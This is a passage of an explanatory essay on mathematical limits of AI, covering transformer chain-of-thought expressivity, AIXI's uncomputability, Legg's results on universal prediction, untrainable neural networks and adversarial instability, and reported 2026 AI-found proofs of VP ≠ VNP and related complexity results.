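A person can't track the cups by glancing at a list of a thousand swaps either, but could work through the list and update the order after each swap, perhaps on paper. A language model can do the same if it writes out intermediate steps, because each new token requires another pass, which can use everything written so far. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how much this helps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model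 gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the cups. If it may grow as any fixed power of the length, suitable transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which computer scientists usually consider efficiently solvable.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues obtained a similar result for transformers that use fixed-precision numbers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* summarises the result as showing that written steps let a model with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

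Adding layers can also help. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can follow the cups in a single pass if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The transformer combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so doubling the list's length adds only one round. If each round took two layers, an 80-layer model could handle 2⁴⁰ swaps, or about a trillion. A limit that applies to lists of unlimited length may therefore never matter for the lists people write.

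In another paper that year, they considered a transformer that receives extra blank tokens and can run the same layers repeatedly. With blank tokens alone, it can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Repeating the layers lets it solve harder problems, and still harder ones if the number of repetitions grows faster with the length of the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) instead examines when a transformer can succeed without its written steps.

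Developers have already adopted the main remedy for the limit on a single pass, since reasoning models write out long series of steps before they answer. These theorems concern what a transformer could do with the right weights, and training may still fail to find those weights. But if reasoning models turn out to be unable to do some task that an efficient algorithm can solve, the limit on a single pass won't be the explanation.

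### An ideal agent that nobody can program

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of a perfect agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing its experience, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

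For example, suppose that only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shorter one counts four times as much, and their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 behind the left door and the longer one predicts none, the left door's expected reward is 0.8. If both programs predict a reward of 0.5 behind the right door, AIXI chooses the left.

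No program can carry out this procedure in general, because it involves infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) investigates how uncomputable the procedure is. Programs can approach some uncomputable answers by guessing and revising. To tell whether another program will ever stop, for instance, a program can answer "no" while the other one runs and switch to "yes" if it stops. Its last answer is always right, though it may be impossible to know which answer is the last.

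Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate the standard version of AIXI even in this way. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and a program may never be able to establish that they are. The other is that the usual definition of an action's long-term value assumes that the agent will survive forever. They then described a version that a program can approximate, which uses a different definition of value and accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

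These results exclude a perfect agent, and people aren't perfect agents. Leike and Hutter also point out that the best policy for any fixed lifetime is computable. Only finitely many things can happen in a limited number of steps, so the policy fits into a finite table like Block's. But no program can take an arbitrary lifetime as input and work out the right table.

Engineers treated AIXI as an ideal to approximate. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published a program that replaced AIXI's set of all programs with a much smaller class of models and estimated future rewards by sampling. It learned to play simple poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. These results are small by today's standards, but they show that an uncomputable ideal can lead to a useful program.

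### Why no program predicts everything

AIXI relies on a theory of prediction by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which also averages over all programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal if its predictions eventually become correct for every computable pattern, and explains that this is not so hard to achieve in theory. Solomonoff's method also learns quickly from data, although no program can carry it out. According to Leike and Hutter, if someone who knew the true probabilities would make E errors, the method makes at most E plus some multiple of √E.

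In 2006 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind four years later, asked whether some program could do nearly as well. His paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers programs that read the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit. A program learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The programs may use unlimited time, memory and data.

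Even so, no program learns every computable sequence. For any predictor, a second program can run it at each step and print the opposite of its prediction. Suppose that a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses the last bit it saw. The simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on defeats it. A predictor that starts with 0 and then guesses the opposite of the last bit would learn that sequence, but it would get every bit of 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on wrong. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help, because the second program can print whichever bit the predictor assigns a lower probability.

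Legg then showed that a predictor must be at least about n bits long to learn every sequence that has a program of at most n bits. For any predictor, a program consisting of the predictor itself and a few instructions for reversing its answers generates a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so if the predictor is much shorter than n bits, the program is at most n bits long.

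A predictor just over n bits long is also enough. The one in Legg's proof stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print endless sequences. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, then uses one that matches the data to make its prediction. After finitely many mistakes, it is always right. The predictor exists, but nobody knows how to write it for large n, because no general method can calculate the number it stores.

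Legg's last theorem is that, beyond some value of n, a formal system can't prove that any particular program learns all the sequences that have programs of up to n bits. Legg puts this value at around 1,000, or only 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of system. The proof resembles that of Chaitin's theorem. If the system contained such a proof, a short program could search for it and then run the predictor it described. The short program would then be just as powerful a predictor, but no predictor that short can have that power.

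He concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Developers now work in much this way, training large networks that nobody fully understands and testing them to find out what they can do. The theorem may even be more of a problem for someone who wants to prove that a machine is fully general than for someone who wants to build it.

These limits don't give people an advantage over machines. If a person's guesses are computable, a program can print a sequence on which every guess is wrong. If they aren't, a friend can still produce such a sequence by listening to each guess and writing down the opposite bit.

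The sequences that require long predictors are also very unlike anything people have to predict. Legg proved that one short program learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can print within 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point on. A sequence that a computer prints at a steady rate easily meets this condition. The short program runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, which soon becomes impractical. So for ordinary sequences the obstacle is the time a predictor needs, and the theorems about length and proof don't apply.

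Legg notes that much the same argument works with a time limit. A fast predictor fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to compute. But that sequence is constructed to defeat the predictor, and the weather, the economy and other people's conversation don't depend on the predictor in that way. An opponent's moves in a game might, which is why good poker players vary their play.

### Smale's 18th problem

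In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale published a list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) quotes the last of them as "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" and traces it to Turing's 1950 paper. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen partly answered the question in 2022 by proving that an accurate neural network can exist even though no training algorithm can find it.

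They considered problems such as reconstructing an image from a limited number of measurements, as a medical scanner does. For any number of digits K greater than 2, they showed that there are classes of problems with all of the following properties:

- Some network solves the problem accurately.
- No training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can produce a network correct to K digits more than half of the time.
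- An algorithm can produce a network correct to K − 1 digits, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need.
- An algorithm can produce a network correct to K − 2 digits from a small amount of data.

So with K = 3, one correct digit is easy to get, two may require an arbitrarily large amount of data, and three are impossible to get reliably. More computing power does not change this.

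The trouble arises because a computer can read real numbers only approximately. Suppose someone has to buy one litre of fuel as cheaply as possible from two suppliers, one charging 1 per litre and the other charging a. If a is even slightly above 1, they should buy everything from the first supplier, and if it is even slightly below, everything from the second. An algorithm can read a to any number of decimal places, but it must eventually output an answer. If every approximation it has read is 1.000, to however many places, the true value may still be slightly above or below 1, so whichever supplier the algorithm picks, the correct choice may be the other one.

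In this example the mistake costs almost nothing, because the prices are nearly equal. Training is often similar, because developers want a network with few errors and don't mind which one they get. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always find the weights that minimise the error of a certain small network, but adds that this doesn't prevent an algorithm from approximating what the network does. The limit is more serious in medical imaging, where two solutions that fit the measurements almost equally well may be different pictures of a patient.

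Engineers have responded by looking for conditions under which training works. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a paper on medical imaging, describes the theory of Antun, Colbrook and Hansen as separating networks that an algorithm can compute from those it can't. Roughly, if a few large components account for most of an image at each level of detail, an algorithm can find a network that is both accurate and stable. Antun, Colbrook and Hansen built one, called FIRENET, to demonstrate this.

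A related theorem concerns stability. A classifier is unstable if a tiny change to its input can change its answer. For example, a network may no longer recognise the cat in a photograph after an imperceptible change to the pixels. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for many simple classification problems, training a network with a fixed architecture will produce one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist for the same problems.

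People seem to do better here than they do with parity or prediction. They have visual illusions, but they usually still see the cat. Of these limits, this one is therefore the most likely to affect machines more than people. But it applies to networks of a fixed size and shape, and the paper finds that stable networks have to vary in size with the input. Some physical process also produced the brain, which is itself a network, so its stability is a reason to expect that other methods can produce stable networks too. And an AI could make some mistakes that people don't and still be general, as long as it did its work as well as they do.

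### The permanent, and what VP ≠ VNP means

Machines recently proved a limit on what machines can do, one that complexity theorists had sought since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square matrix, or table of numbers. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. If the rows are 1, 2 and 3, 4, it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The better-known determinant is ad − bc, which is −2 for the same matrix.

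For larger matrices, each way of choosing one entry from every row and column gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. The permanent is useful for counting. If each row stands for a worker and each column for a job, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

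A 30 × 30 matrix has about 2.7 × 10³² such products. One can find the determinant without calculating them all, because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged. Doing this repeatedly turns most of the entries into zeros and takes about 9,000 multiplications. The method depends on the minus signs, so it fails for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps for an n × n matrix, or roughly a billion for this one. The number of steps doubles with each added row and column.

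In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent of a matrix. VP (the V is for Valiant) is roughly the class of formulas that can be calculated in a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables. VNP contains the sums one gets by taking a formula in VP, setting some of its variables to 0 or 1 in every possible way, and adding up the results. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) compares VP and VNP with P and NP, which concern how hard it is to find out whether a solution exists rather than to add something up over all the candidates. Valiant showed that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so VP and VNP differ exactly if the permanent isn't in VP.

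On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean. OpenAI's proof came about four hours later, also with a Lean version.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's lower bound. Any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least

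2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

of them to calculate the permanent of an n × n matrix. The Ω means that the bound holds up to a constant factor in the exponent. To compare this with a power of n, take the constant to be 1 and use logarithms to base 2. The bound then equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). This power increases without limit as n grows, so the bound eventually overtakes n², n³ and every other fixed power.

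It does so very slowly. When n is 256, log n is 8 and its cube root is 2, so the bound is 256², or 65,536. The matrix has that many entries, so at this size the bound adds almost nothing to what was already obvious. It reaches n³ only when n is about 134 million. Most experts probably expect the true minimum to be far higher, perhaps close to the 2ⁿ of the best known method, but nobody has proved that.

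The theorem covers every method of this kind, including those nobody has invented. Sceptics about general AI would like a result this general, but it applies to people too. Someone who calculates a permanent with pencil and paper also adds and multiplies, only much more slowly than a computer, and nobody can see the answer without calculating it. The inability to calculate large permanents therefore doesn't make a machine less capable than a person.

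Approximation is also much easier than exact calculation. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an efficient way to use random sampling to estimate the permanent of any matrix without negative entries as closely as one likes. Their method can estimate the number of ways a company can assign its workers to jobs.

Matrix multiplication is another example, and its limit matters more in practice. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the method taught in schools takes about n³ steps, and for decades many experts believed that the best possible method would take barely more than n². Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes an OpenAI proof from 24 November that the correct exponent is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, the school method takes about a trillion steps, and n^(9/4) is a billion. OpenAI's models had already found a method with this exponent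 in October, so the limit can be reached. Current AI models spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, so the exponent restricts how efficient that work can become as matrices grow. But it leaves a great deal of room for improvement, and the same limit applies to people.

### What remains open about P and NP

VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle whether P equals NP. Besides adding and multiplying numbers, an ordinary computer can look at their individual digits, compare them and use the results to determine its next step. A problem that is hard to solve with arithmetic alone may be easy with these other operations.

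Computational Complexity shows how different the two settings can be. Deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula is one of the hardest problems in NP. The corresponding question for an arithmetic formula is whether it ever gives anything other than zero, which is easy to test by trying random numbers. If the formula has degree 10 and isn't always zero, whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000 will give zero at most 1% of the time, so a few trials will almost certainly produce a nonzero value.

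For ordinary circuits, the closest equivalent of the new theorem would be that small circuits with few layers can't count the solutions to problems in NP. Fortnow writes that this would be a major result, although weaker than showing that small circuits can't solve those problems at all. He adds that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even the weaker result.

Anthropic's proof ends with a diagonalisation, an old technique that may be useful again. A diagonalisation constructs something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Turing used one to show that no program can determine which programs stop, and Legg's sequence of opposite bits is another. Aaronson thinks the diagonalisation lets the proof avoid one of the known barriers to proving that P and NP differ.

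Some expected limits have turned out not to exist. Many results about hard problems depended on the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the logical form of the seating problem in which each request names three guests, must grow exponentially with the number of guests. OpenAI's models refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps for n guests, with an exponent that grows a little more slowly than n.

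Results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they have lost their support. One such result was that finding a group of k mutual acquaintances among n people takes about as long as checking every group of that size. Anyone who had used the hypothesis to argue that general AI is impossible would have had to withdraw the argument. The Ingenia theorem isn't affected, because it relies on a weaker assumption about NP. The new algorithm also yields no new results for other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

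The refutation makes no practical difference to 3-SAT either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of the algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility unless the variables and clauses number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, far more than any computer could store. A theorem can thus remove a limit in principle without helping to solve real problems, just as the bound on the permanent establishes a limit without affecting matrices of ordinary size.

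As of early December 2026, nobody has proved whether P equals NP. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. Fortnow thinks the question is still far out of reach for both people and machines, because the new proof provides no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. A day after Fortnow's post, when the matrix multiplication result was also out, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was "not far".
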